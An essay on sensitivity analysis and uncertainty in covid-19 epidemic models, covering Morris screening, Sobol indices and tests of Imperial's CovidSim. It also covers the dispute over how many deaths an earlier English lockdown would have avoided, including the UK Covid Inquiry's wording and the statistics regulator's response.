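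Varying one input at a time takes only 39 runs to test 19 inputs at three values each, but the result depends on the starting point. Suppose a model is y = a × b, where a and b can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the modeller starts from a = b = 0 and varies a, y stays at 0 because b is 0. The same happens when the modeller varies b. The method therefore detects no effect from either input, although y can take any value from 0 to 1.

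A better starting point helps only in part. At a = b = 0.5, the product y = ab is 0.25, and raising either input to 1 adds 0.25. Adding the two effects predicts y = 0.75 when both inputs are 1, but the true value is 1. Changing one input at a time misses the interaction, the extra effect of changing both together. Epidemic models contain many such products. The transmission rate, for example, is the contact rate times the chance of infection per contact, so if the baseline includes a strict lockdown, the chance of infection per contact will look unimportant.

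### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991 to repeat the one-at-a-time step from many starting points. The change in output for each unit of change in input i is called its elementary effect:

EE_i = [y(x_1, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_d) − y(x_1, …, x_d)] / Δ

Here d is the number of inputs and Δ is the size of the step. The procedure is:

1. Choose a random combination of input values and run the model.
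2. Change each input in turn by Δ, keeping the earlier changes, and run the model after each change. This takes d + 1 runs in all and gives one elementary effect for every input.
3. Repeat from other random combinations, usually between 10 and 50 of them.
4. For each input, calculate the average size of its effects and their standard deviation.

A large average means that the input matters, and a large standard deviation means that its effect depends on the starting point, either because the input interacts with others or because its effect is nonlinear. In the model y = a × b, the elementary effect of a is b. Its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.29, so the screening finds both the effect and the interaction that one-at-a-time variation from zero missed.

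Morris screening takes 400 runs with 19 inputs and 20 starting points. It is good for identifying inputs a modeller can safely ignore, but it doesn't measure the share of the output's uncertainty that each remaining input causes.

### Sobol indices

Ilya Sobol, a Russian mathematician, supplied that share. The first-order Sobol index of an input is

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

The numerator asks how much the average output, taken over all the other inputs, varies as x_i changes. The index is also the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if someone discovered the exact value of x_i. For y = a × b, with a and b independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

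1. The average of y is 1/4 and the average of y² is 1/9, so the variance of y is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144.
2. If a is known, the average of y is a/2. The variance of a is 1/12, so the variance of a/2 is 1/48, or 3/144.
3. The first-order index of a is therefore 3/7, and by symmetry so is that of b.
4. The two indices add up to 6/7. The remaining 1/7 is the interaction.

The total index of a is its own index plus the interaction, or 4/7. Before dropping an input, a modeller should check that its total index is close to zero, since an input with no effect on average can still matter in combination with others.

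An input's index depends on how uncertain the input currently is as well as on its role in the model. If research narrows b to between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula is still y = a × b, but the index of a rises from 43% to 95% and that of b falls to 4%. An input that the modeller holds fixed has an index of zero, even if the output depends strongly on it. The calculation above requires the inputs to be independent.

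### Six thousand runs of CovidSim

In spring 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked modellers from other fields to help epidemiologists. Those who took part included Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, who specialised in the uncertainty of large computer simulations. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), they took the model as given and varied its inputs to see how much the predicted deaths changed.

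They could not try every combination. Three values for each of only 19 inputs would take 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, runs. They therefore narrowed the list in stages:

1. They sorted the 940 inputs into three groups, for the control measures, the disease, and the geography and network of places.
2. With advice from Imperial's own team, they chose 60 to vary and gave each a range from data or expert opinion, treating every value in the range as equally likely.
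3. They ran three exploratory rounds with an algorithm that starts with every input at one value. It adds runs only for the inputs, or combinations of inputs, where the model departs most from a running approximation of it.
4. They kept the 19 inputs that the algorithm had picked out at least once and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios on a Polish supercomputer.

Some inputs are lists, and varying their entries separately would make no sense. For the relative number of contacts at each age, the team kept the shape of the list and varied a single number that exaggerates or flattens it.

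Both scenarios came from Report 9 and combined four measures: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, general social distancing, and closing schools and universities. In the simulation, closures and distancing start when weekly new intensive-care cases rise above one threshold and stop when they fall below another. The last three rows of the table use the standard deviation divided by the mean, so quantities in different units are comparable.

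| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Variance in deaths due to the top three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs acting separately | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
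| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |

In both scenarios, the three inputs with the largest effect were the latent period, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the contacts that remain under social distancing. CWI (2021), the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked, pointed out that two of the three concern human behaviour, which is hard to model but can be influenced by governments. The inputs for geography and places had little effect, although they account for much of the detail that distinguishes CovidSim from a simple compartmental model.

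The latent period mattered most only briefly, in the first weeks. A rough calculation with the SEIR model shows why. The test fixed R0 and varied the latent period from 3 to 6 days. If R0 is 2.4 and people are infectious for 1.9 days after the latent period, infections double every 3.1 days with a 3-day latent period and every 4.7 days with a 6-day one. These assumptions give roughly the average interval between infections used in Report 9. After a month, the faster epidemic is eleven times as large.

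The wide range tested for the delay before isolation favored it in this ranking. Report 9 assumed a delay of one day, and the test covered values from half a day to three and a half days. The relative spread of this input is 0.43, more than twice the average. A narrower range would have lowered its index, as it did for b.

### How to read a threefold amplification

The abstract says that CovidSim magnifies uncertainty in the inputs "by up to 300%". This figure is a ratio that compares the combined effect of 19 uncertain inputs with the average uncertainty of one. Any model that multiplies several uncertain numbers together will have a ratio above 1. The ratio is 1.5 for y = a × b, and 3.2 for the product of nine independent inputs that each have a relative spread of 0.195. The exponential growth of an epidemic magnifies errors further, so a ratio of 2 or 3 is unremarkable and doesn't suggest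 a defect in the code. The magnification still matters, because a single predicted number of deaths doesn't show that modest doubts about the inputs make it uncertain by 40% or 60%.

For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths over two years, and the newer version of the code gives 9,500 with the original inputs. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that. Report 9's number was near the bottom of the range containing the middle 68% of outcomes, and the distribution had a long tail, with totals five to six times as high.

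Two things probably pushed the average up. Because growth is exponential, an error that speeds up the epidemic adds more deaths than an equal error that slows it removes. Some ranges were also not centred on Report 9's values. The range for the isolation delay was centred on two days, twice Report 9's value, and a longer delay means more infections. The range for household compliance with quarantine ran from Report 9's 50% up to 90%, and higher compliance means fewer infections, but that input had less influence. Part of the doubling therefore reflects the team's choice of ranges.

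The higher average was closer to what happened, as the University of Amsterdam (2020) noted, but still far too low. In the stricter scenario, observed British deaths were clearly above the predictions. The predictions for the looser scenario were closer but still didn't match the observed deaths well. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic started too slowly, and Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real one must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed.

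### What the test held fixed

The ranges missed the deaths largely because the test varied the less important of the uncertain inputs. Edeling and colleagues treated R0, the intensive-care thresholds, the starting conditions and the set of measures as parts of the scenario and kept them fixed within each set of runs. In Report 9's tables, with all four measures in force, predicted deaths range from 5,600 if R0 is 2.0 and the measures start at 60 weekly intensive-care cases to 48,000 if R0 is 2.6 and they start at 400. This roughly ninefold difference arises with all 19 tested inputs at their default values.

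The fatality rate is also missing from the final 19 parameters. Report 9 estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a credible interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. In an epidemic without thresholds, the number of deaths is proportional to this rate.

The team also ran the model with thresholds calculated from data. It multiplied the average number of hospital admissions on 25 March 2020 (1,987) by the share of patients who went on to intensive care (12%) to get a starting threshold of 238. The same calculation for the end of the stay-at-home order in May gave a stopping threshold of 46. The predictions still missed the observed deaths, and the team concluded that adjusting R0 and the starting conditions would work better. However, the 1,987 is a seven-day rolling average, which appears to be a number per day, while CovidSim's thresholds count cases per week. If so, the thresholds should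 have been about seven times higher and the measures in these runs began much too early, which weakens the check.

A more basic limitation is that nobody fitted the inputs to data. Each of the 3,000 runs used values drawn independently of the other runs and counted equally, whether or not its epidemic resembled the British one. Fitting would have removed the runs in which the epidemic grew at the wrong speed, and the errors in the remaining inputs would have partly cancelled each other.

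Fitting CovidSim to data in mid-March 2020 would have made the first weeks of the projection much more certain but left most of the later uncertainty, as with the city's three possible epidemics. It would have ruled out many combinations of the latent period and R0. It could not have narrowed the other two of the three most influential inputs, which concern isolation and distancing, because those measures had not started.

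Fitting would also have shifted the central predictions if R0 had been allowed to vary. Rice and colleagues, who reran CovidSim independently, mention that British cases may have been doubling about every three days in early March. In the SEIR calculation above, with CovidSim's default latent period of 4.6 days, cases double every 4.0 days if R0 is 2.4 and every 3.0 days if R0 is 3.0. A latent period of three days with an R0 of 2.4 would match the data just as well.

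The test therefore made the range too wide in one respect, because it included epidemics that the data contradicted, and too narrow in another, because it left out the uncertainty in R0. Edeling and colleagues acknowledged both limits and suggested replacing CovidSim with a fast approximation, so that modellers could fit the most influential inputs by Bayesian methods and then repeat the exercise over several scenarios.

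Varying only the random numbers changed the results much less than varying the 19 inputs did. The model's structure was a more serious source of uncertainty, and no choice of inputs could remove it. CovidSim did not explicitly represent the spread of the virus in hospitals and care homes, which accounted for a significant part of the British epidemic.

### Rerunning Report 9

One basic test of a model is whether other people can reproduce its results. Imperial had not published the original code when it released Report 9. It later worked with Microsoft and others on a rewritten version, and *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to reproduce the tables in Report 9. Edeling's group obtained the original code and reproduced the results exactly on one cloud-computing system, but not on a Linux machine.

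Rice and colleagues ran the rewritten code with Imperial's March parameters and averaged ten runs of each scenario. The totals for deaths and intensive-care demand were essentially the same as Report 9's. Small differences remained because the new version used a different population data set and a different method of assigning people to schools and workplaces. Deaths varied by around 5%, and the date of the national peak by around five days, between runs that differed only in their random numbers. The date on which an outbreak reached a particular town varied by months, so CovidSim was not suited to local forecasts despite its geographical detail.

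Rice and colleagues then compared the model with the deaths recorded by June 2020. In the simulations, they started the measures on 23 March, the day of the real lockdown, and adjusted the start of the epidemic so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April. An R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best. Report 9 had used 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and examined values from 2.0 to 2.6. Rice and colleagues acknowledged that changing other parameters could also have made the model fit the deaths.

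Graeme Ackland, one of the four researchers, wrote an opinion piece for The BMJ, the medical journal that published the study. In *Covid-19* (2020), Ackland wrote that with hindsight the Imperial model "has proved remarkably accurate". This seems to contradict Edeling's finding that the model described the deaths badly. Both groups ran the same model, but Rice's group adjusted R0 and the starting point after seeing the deaths, while Edeling's group kept Report 9's values. CovidSim could reproduce the first wave when fitted to its deaths, which some models can't do, but that isn't a successful prediction.

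The fit was also worse for the share of people infected, which had not been used in the fitting. It implied that about 10% of people had caught the virus in the first wave, while antibody surveys at the time found about 5%. Rice and colleagues mention that the surveys may have missed some immune people, which would narrow the gap.

### Why closing schools raised the death toll

The rerun attracted attention mainly for a result that was already in Report 9. One table in that report compares measures that last three months, except for social distancing of people over 70, which lasts four. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70 saved the most lives. Closing schools and universities as well increased the total number of deaths. The ranges in the table below cover different thresholds for starting the measures.

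| Reduction compared with doing nothing | Deaths, R0 = 2.4 | Deaths, R0 = 2.2 | Peak intensive-care demand, R0 = 2.4 | Peak intensive-care demand, R0 = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without closures | 49–50% | 49% | 67% | 69% |
| With closures | 29–32% | 19–24% | 69–81% | 48–75% |

Report 9 predicted 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if R0 was 2.4 and nobody did anything, so in this comparison the closures cost about 100,000 lives. Ackland's group first took the result for a mistake. When they reproduced it and broke the deaths down by age, they found the following sequence:

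1. Without closures, the epidemic passes through the population in a single wave while the measures are in force. Most of the people infected are young, and few of them die.
2. With closures, the first wave is much smaller, so most young people are still susceptible when schools reopen.
3. A second wave then spreads among the young.
4. The protection of the over-70s ends while many younger people are still infectious, and a third wave reaches the old.

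The death toll in these simulations depends mainly on who catches the disease, because the risk of dying from it differs so much with age. Report 9 put that risk at 9.3% for people over 80 and 0.03% for people in their twenties. Rice and colleagues also tested the suspicion that children kept at home would infect older relatives, but raising the infection rate at home to an extreme level made little difference to the result.

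In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, several experts objected to how people would read this finding. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, called the scenario probably unrealistic and said that nobody should take it as a prediction. Matt Keeling, a modeller at Warwick, said the crucial assumption was that all measures stop after three months and the second wave then runs uncontrolled. By the time the study came out, the government was already bringing measures back. Keeling also objected to the idea that one model had caused the lockdown, since several groups had been advising the government. Paul McKeigue, another Edinburgh epidemiologist, considered the methods sound given the model, but noted that critics thought the model's epidemics were too large.

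Keeling's objection rules out using the result as an argument for keeping schools open in autumn 2020. Report 9 itself supports the objection. In its scenario with R0 at 2.4 and measures switching on and off for two years, adding school closures to isolation, quarantine and general distancing cut predicted deaths from 85,000 to 8,700. In the same model, then, closing schools adds 100,000 deaths or prevents 76,000, depending on what happens after the first three months. Neither figure allows for a vaccine, which arrived within a year.

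In their reply to readers, Rice and colleagues accepted that the speed of the second wave and the peak demand for intensive care were very sensitive to later measures. They maintained that the result about school closures was robust, as was the second wave, which occurred in every simulation where the measures ended. They had also found that a 211-day lockdown sometimes prevented a second wave and that even 300 days did not guarantee this, though they warned against taking these numbers literally. Their claim about schools holds across the R0 values and thresholds in the table. It does not hold if the government can bring measures back, so "robust" here means robust to changes in the parameters under one assumed policy.

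Report 9 made a similar claim, that the relative effectiveness of policies hardly depended on R0 between 2.0 and 2.6. Its table supports this for deaths but not for intensive care. Adding closures lowers peak demand at every threshold if R0 is 2.4, but raises it at three of the four thresholds if R0 is 2.2. At those three, the ranking of the policies with and without closures depends on a difference in R0 that the available data could not have detected.

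### What Report 9 did and did not claim

Edeling and colleagues, whose results look most damaging for Report 9, also gave the best defence of it. They stressed that Ferguson's group never claimed that simulations with its parameters would match the deaths of the following months. The report's main message was that governments would need to "layer multiple interventions" and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

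The tests do not change that conclusion. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) compared three packages of measures for four values of R0 and five thresholds. The package with all four measures led to the fewest deaths in all 20 combinations. Even the long tail of Edeling's group's results for the stricter scenario, roughly 45,000 to 50,000 deaths, is about a tenth of the 510,000 predicted for doing nothing.

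Predicting the deaths from an unchecked epidemic hardly required CovidSim. Report 9 expected 81% of the population to catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected to die, which gives around 470,000 deaths in a population of about 65 million. In their reply, Rice and colleagues also said that nobody should have needed a supercomputer to see this. The estimate depends heavily on the fatality rate and only weakly on R0, and none of the other inputs matters much. With the fatality rate at the ends of its credible interval, the total would be about 210,000 or 740,000, and either would have led to the same conclusion about doing nothing.

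The defence works less well for the detailed projections. Nguyen (2024), a philosopher of science, argues that even in March 2020 an exact match between the model's output and the epidemic would have been surprising, because the model plausibly differed from the real country in ways that affected the spread. If modellers could expect a mismatch, they could also have said how large it might be. Report 9 did warn of very large uncertainties about transmission, the effect of the measures and people's behaviour. But it gave totals such as 8,700 deaths without intervals, and its tables varied only R0 and the thresholds for starting and stopping the measures. The death count that Rice's group used as its starting point, 15,600 by 9 April, already exceeded the 8,700 projected over two years in that scenario.

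The uncertainty analysis would have been difficult to finish in time. Edeling's group needed thousands of supercomputer runs and published almost a year after the lockdown. But a Morris screening of the 20 or so inputs that the modellers doubted most was feasible. It would have taken a few hundred runs and would probably have shown ministers that the projected deaths depended most on how people would behave.

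## A disputed result: deaths avoidable by an earlier English lockdown

In November 2025 a public inquiry reported that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the March 2020 lockdown had begun a week earlier. This counterfactual estimate came from Imperial College, but not from CovidSim. Ferguson (2023) told the inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that CovidSim took too much computing to refit whenever new data arrived. From April 2020 the Imperial group used a compartmental model, SirCovid, for most of its work on the British epidemic.

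### The model and its estimate

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted this kind of model to the English epidemic up to 2 December 2020. Imperial had published an earlier version as Report 41. The model divides the population of each of seven regions into 19 groups: 17 age groups, care home residents and care home staff. In Report 41 each group has 36 states, which cover the stages of infection, the wards a patient may pass through and whether the hospital has confirmed the diagnosis, so each region has 684 states.

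The model is much less flexible than this suggests, because only 26 of its parameters are free. The modellers took other values from published studies or from their own analysis of 17,702 hospital patients, which gave the length of each stay and the risk of dying at each age. They fitted the free parameters to daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, swab tests and blood surveys. The blood surveys help separate the number of people infected from the deadliness of the disease, which is impossible from deaths alone. The modellers fitted each region separately, using particle filtering inside MCMC.

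Twelve of the 26 parameters describe how transmission changed over time. The model multiplies most contact rates by a function b(t), which represents everything that made contacts more or less risky, including government measures, people's own caution and the weather. The function is made of straight lines and can change slope on only 12 dates, which the modellers chose to match government announcements and measures. The first three are 16 March 2020, when the government advised people to work from home and avoid contact; 23 March, when it announced the lockdown; and 25 March, when the modellers assumed the lockdown was in full effect.

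The fitted model gave an R0 of 2.8 and an R of 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown. The team concluded that only national lockdowns had consistently brought R below 1. To estimate the effect of timing, they reran the model with different lockdown dates. Locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). The lockdown's end date mattered much less. Relaxing it two weeks sooner added 9,400 deaths by December, and the interval included zero.

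### Wood and Wit's refit

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the Report 41 model to relax its assumptions one at a time. Their main objection was to b(t), which describes how transmission changes over time. The model sets b(t) by its values on 12 dates, so it has to stay flat until 16 March and then follow a straight line to 23 March. But the government had started a public information campaign on 4 March, told people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March, and closed schools, pubs and restaurants on 20 March. If transmission started to fall on 10 March and had fallen substantially by 20 March, no choice of the 12 values could reproduce that.

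Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a smoothing spline, a flexible curve with 80 coefficients. A roughness penalty, estimated from the data, keeps the curve from following noise. Their model therefore has more adjustable numbers than the one they criticised. They objected that the earlier model was too rigid where it mattered most.

Wood and Wit also changed two fixed values that Report 41 had taken from published studies, after checking those studies and finding different numbers.

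| Average delay | Report 41 | Wood and Wit | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | 4.6 days | 5.8 days | The cited study gives a mean of 5.5 days, and a later review that includes it gives 5.8 |
| Symptoms to hospital | 4 days | 6.5 days | The 4 days in the cited study is a median, and the mean is longer |
| Infection to hospital | 8.6 days | 12.3 days | Sum of the two |

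Infections aren't recorded on the day they happen, so the model dates them by counting back from events such as hospital admissions. With the longer delays, the estimated infection dates for any given admission are almost four days earlier, which is a large shift because the government's main measures all came within about ten days of each other.

Wood and Wit made their changes in sequence, showing how much each one contributed. In Report 41, R was far above 1 in every region on the eve of the lockdown. With the flexible curve and the original delays, it was about 1. Shortening the time between one infection and the next made little difference. With the corrected delays as well, R fell below 1 some days before the lockdown, so new infections were already declining when it began. The result did not change when they cut the roughness penalty to a quarter of its value, so the smoothing does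 not seem to have caused it.

They had two further objections. The first concerns the assumed noise. Report 41 gave hospital and death counts a variance of

μ + μ²/κ, with κ = 2

where μ is the count that the model expects. If the model expects 200 deaths in a day, the standard deviation is about 140, whereas independent deaths would give 14. Wood and Wit saw no sign in the hospital deaths of more than this ordinary scatter. Assuming ten times as much makes the data count for less and the prior assumptions for more. The model also treated the errors in bed occupancy on different days as independent, although most patients who are in a bed on Tuesday are still there on Wednesday. The occupancy problem turned out not to affect the timing, because their basic conclusions were the same with the original treatment of those data.

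The second objection is that the published curves compare a filtered past with an unfiltered alternative. Particle filtering can make a model with wrong equations follow the data by repeatedly selecting unlikely chance events. A counterfactual has no data to follow, so the model has to run without that help. The comparison is therefore risky unless a posterior predictive check first shows that the unfiltered model can reproduce the past. Report 41 did not include this check, but nobody has shown how far the filtered and unfiltered curves differ, so the omission is not a demonstrated error.

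The refit does not match some of the hospital data, especially in the two northern regions, partly because it leaves out infections caught in hospital. In regions far from London, its estimate of R rises at first, which Wood and Wit think is probably an artefact of starting each region's epidemic separately. Their intervals for the date when R fell below 1 leave out most of the uncertainty about the delays, even though the date depends on those delays in their results.

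Neither version of the model separates people who stayed at home under lockdown from key workers who did not. If a lockdown works, average R should dip and then recover, because a growing share of the remaining infections is among people still going to work. A spline can follow this pattern, unlike a straight line. Dividing the population into the two groups would be more realistic, but it might not improve the fit. Whitehouse, Rimella and Whiteley (2025) point out in their contribution to the Discussion that data cannot distinguish parameters when the processes those parameters describe look the same in a large population.

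Knock and colleagues published their study in a journal in July 2021 without referring to this criticism, but they had changed the model. By Wood and Wit's account, the team had added a stage before hospital admission, which shortened the time between infections, and had estimated the noise from the data. The new estimate of R before the first lockdown was below 1 in London and slightly lower than the earlier estimate in the other regions. The 12 dates, the two disputed delays and the main results stayed the same.

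### Evidence on when infections peaked

Statisticians can also estimate past infections without an epidemic model. Wood did this in a paper in *Biometrics* and found that infections were probably falling before all three English lockdowns. The method starts from daily deaths and works backwards:

expected deaths on day t = Σ e^f(t − d) × π(d)

Here e^f(t − d) is the number of people infected d days earlier who later died, and π(d) is the chance that a fatal infection lasts d days. The method finds the smooth curve f that best fits the deaths. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) bases π on more than 24,000 fatal cases. In this distribution, half of the deaths come within about 23 days of infection and nearly all within two months.

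They applied the method to ten European countries. Infections peaked at the time of lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the others, infections peaked earlier or fell without a full lockdown. The paper also explains why a fall in deaths after lockdown is misleading. Governments lock down as a last resort, while deaths are still rising, and deaths lag infections by weeks. Deaths will therefore rise until the lockdown and fall some time afterwards, whether or not the lockdown caused the fall.

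The best evidence on this side comes from the REACT-2 study, which tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms had begun. Moving those dates back by 5.8 days, Wood and Wit found that infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown took effect on 24 March, and that R fell below 1 about four days before it. This evidence does not depend on how long patients take to reach hospital or to die, but it does rely on people's memory of dates months earlier. Some of those who reported symptoms in early March also probably had another illness. Wood and colleagues accept this but argue that there were too few such cases to produce the whole decline.

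Knock's study, a study of European countries by Seth Flaxman's team at Imperial, and one by Paul Birrell's team at Cambridge all found that infections rose until the eve of the lockdown. Wood and colleagues argue that much of this result was built into the assumptions of all three. Flaxman's model let R change only when government policy changed, and Birrell's kept the contact rate constant until the lockdown. When Wood put a flexible curve into Flaxman's model for England, the rise up to the lockdown disappeared. Because the three studies share this kind of assumption, their agreement adds little support for the result.

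Ferguson's statement to the inquiry includes evidence from hospital data rather than a transmission model. English hospitals reported 2,836 newly diagnosed patients in the week of 16 to 22 March and 9,117 the following week, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 days. With Ferguson's figure of nine days for the average delay from infection to admission, infections more than tripled between the weeks ending 13 and 20 March, which is hard to reconcile with a peak around 15 March. If the delay was 12.3 days, as in the refit, these patients were infected in the weeks ending 10 and 17 March, and a mid-March peak is possible. Some of the increase also came from better reporting, because about a tenth of hospital trusts sent no figures before 21 March. Ferguson acknowledges that the second week's count may reflect some slowing caused by the measures of 16 March.

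Most of the objections to Wood's reconstructions appeared in the discussion published with the 2025 paper. Mike Tildesley, an epidemic modeller at Warwick, noted that a curve based on deaths describes only the people who died. These people were mostly old or ill, had received official advice to take care days before the lockdown, and may have cut their contacts earlier than everyone else. This is a good objection to the deaths method, but it does not explain the REACT-2 result, which comes from a sample of the general population.

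Jason Wyse and colleagues asked whether a smooth curve might blur a sudden change in transmission. If infections surged and then collapsed on one day, smoothing would spread out the collapse and might make it appear to start too early. Wood had tested this case in the earlier work and found the timing robust. Another group of discussants objected that deaths alone cannot settle the question, that the early peak comes partly from the modelling assumptions, and that Wood's group had not explained what stopped the growth. They asked for a test against other data, such as records of people's movements. The missing explanation is a gap, because if infections peaked on 15 March, they stopped growing before the government had asked the general public to keep their distance.

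The evidence does not support a confident claim that infections were surging everywhere until 23 March. The case for an earlier peak is stronger, and even Imperial's published model now has R below 1 in London by that date. But the two accounts differ by about a week, and an error of a few days in a delay or in people's memories would explain much of that gap.

An earlier peak would not mean that the lockdown was useless. Wood and Wit say so themselves, and they read the dip in R afterwards as a sign that the lockdown worked. Tildesley argued that the lockdown was meant to push R as low as possible for as long as possible, and that people might have relaxed if the government had announced that no lockdown was needed.

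Sweden is the usual test of what happens without a lockdown, and the two sides interpret it differently. Wood and colleagues note that Imperial projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths there under social distancing of the whole population, and that fewer than 6,000 people died. Ferguson rejects this kind of criticism because it equates suppression, which the group had modelled, with lockdown. Swedes cut their contacts almost as much as people in Denmark and many other countries, although their government relied mainly on advice. Ferguson says R took longer to fall below 1 in Sweden and did not fall as far. Sweden shows that advice can be enough in one country, but Ferguson says "we will never know" whether it would have been enough in Britain.

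### From estimate to headline

Ferguson had told a parliamentary committee on 10 June 2020 that measures a week earlier might have halved the deaths up to that date. The 2023 statement to the inquiry gave a figure of 48% from the later modelling. It described the scenario as moving the lockdown from 23 March to 16 March and applied the figure to deaths up to the end of November.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on government decisions on 20 November 2025. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that modelling shows England alone would then have had approximately 23,000 fewer deaths up to 1 July. The executive summary went further, stating that modelling "has established" a 48% reduction. The 23,000 is the difference between Knock's two central estimates, 48,600 and 25,600, which is a 47% reduction. The inquiry's 48%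 is Ferguson's figure for the period to November, applied to deaths up to July, but this makes little difference to the result.

The uncertainty in the estimate was lost as others repeated it. If actual deaths are held at 48,600, the interval for the earlier lockdown implies that about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths would have been avoided. Even that range assumes that the model's structure, its 12 dates and its fixed delays are right. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* (2025) reported that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths". Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved* quoted a more careful sentence from the inquiry, containing the words "the evidence suggests".

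After a complaint about the executive summary, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the inquiry in February 2026. The regulator had no formal authority over the report and said that it was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions. It said that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" expressed too much confidence in the 48%, because a model's result depends on assumptions as well as on the uncertainty that an interval can measure. It also said that the summary risked misleading readers about what the 23,000 referred to. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the simulation moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the mandatory lockdown a week earlier, which the journal article had not made explicit.

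Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied on 19 February in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). He accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report had used "estimated" and "could have". The inquiry kept its finding that a lockdown one week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, saying that this rested on all the evidence and not on one model. It did not think the point about the voluntary measures changed anything. It promised stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and said it would publish the letter beside the report.

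### Moving the lockdown or moving everything

The reply understates the importance of the point about voluntary measures, as a simplified epidemic shows. Suppose that infections grew at a rate of 0.17 per day until 16 March, doubling about every four days, and fell at 0.06 per day after 23 March. The two sides disagree about whether infections in the week between were still growing, at 0.10 per day, or already falling, at 0.03 per day. The table gives the reduction in total infections, and so roughly in deaths, for two ways of acting a week earlier.

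| What moves a week earlier | Infections still growing from 16 to 23 March | Infections already falling from 16 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| All the changes in behaviour | 70% | 70% |
| Only the lockdown, which then starts on 16 March | 55% | 12% |

If everything is moved earlier together, the reduction depends only on how fast infections grew before anyone changed their behaviour. It doesn't matter which measure stopped the growth, so the dispute over R on the eve of the lockdown barely affects this result. If only the lockdown is moved, the reduction depends on which value of R is right. A reader of the executive summary would have taken the 23,000 as the effect of moving only the lockdown, but the model had calculated something closer to the effect of moving everything.

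Moving everything a week earlier also assumes that people would have become cautious that much sooner. The government could have brought forward its advice, but part of the change in March was a response to the news, which was less alarming a week earlier. Wood and Wit similarly object that b(t) combines government measures with the weather and people's own caution, so the model cannot identify the effect of the measures alone. They conclude that it offers no sound basis for statements about deaths under a different timing. That is fair for the exact number of deaths, but too strong if it means that nothing can be said. Infections were doubling every four or five days in early March, so anything that cut contacts sooner would have reduced the size of the first wave.

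Knock's estimate of 47% is well below the 70% in the table. Ferguson explained that the reduction was not larger because the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a smaller spring wave. That can apply to the 48% for deaths up to November, but not to the 47% for deaths up to 1 July. Lower immunity would also have slowed the decline in spring, but only a little. It is unclear what accounts for the rest of the gap. In the same model, locking down a week later multiplied deaths by 2.7, which fits a doubling time of about five days, but the reduction from locking down a week earlier fits a doubling time of more than seven days.

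The letters settled how the inquiry should have worded the estimate and what the modellers had simulated. The regulator did not examine whether the model was right, and neither letter covers the disputed delays or the 12 dates. The inquiry's other main claim, that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions like those of 16 March had come sooner, depends on those delays and dates. In Knock's model, the voluntary measures left R above 1 in most regions, so starting them earlier would have postponed the growth without stopping it. The claim fits better with Wood and Wit's version, in which R was already below 1 before the lockdown.

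Better modelling is unlikely to settle which version is right, because the necessary data do not exist. Ferguson had been urging systematic surveillance since February 2020. Wood and colleagues argue that a random survey would have needed only a fraction of the 6,000 tests a day available by 20 March, and would have shown directly whether infections were still rising. The first such survey began sampling on 25 April.

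## How real forecasts have scored

Anyone can check a forecast of next week's hospital admissions a week later, but nobody can rerun March 2020 to check an estimate of what an earlier lockdown would have done. Since the 2013–14 season, CDC has organised influenza forecasting challenges that compare forecasts with later data, and researchers built similar systems, called forecast hubs, for covid-19 in 2020. Each week, teams submit forecasts for the same places and weeks, in the same format and by the same deadline. The organisers store every submission, combine them into a joint forecast, and later score them all. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that lets a new hub start quickly in an emergency.

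The deadline makes the record valuable because a team cannot adjust R0 after seeing the deaths, as Rice and colleagues did with CovidSim. The scores therefore measure prediction rather than fit.

### Coverage

Hub teams usually submit a median and several prediction intervals instead of a single number. The simplest check on the intervals is their coverage. For M forecasts with intervals from l_i to u_i and outcomes y_i, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) defines it as

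C = (number of forecasts with l_i ≤ y_i ≤ u_i) / M

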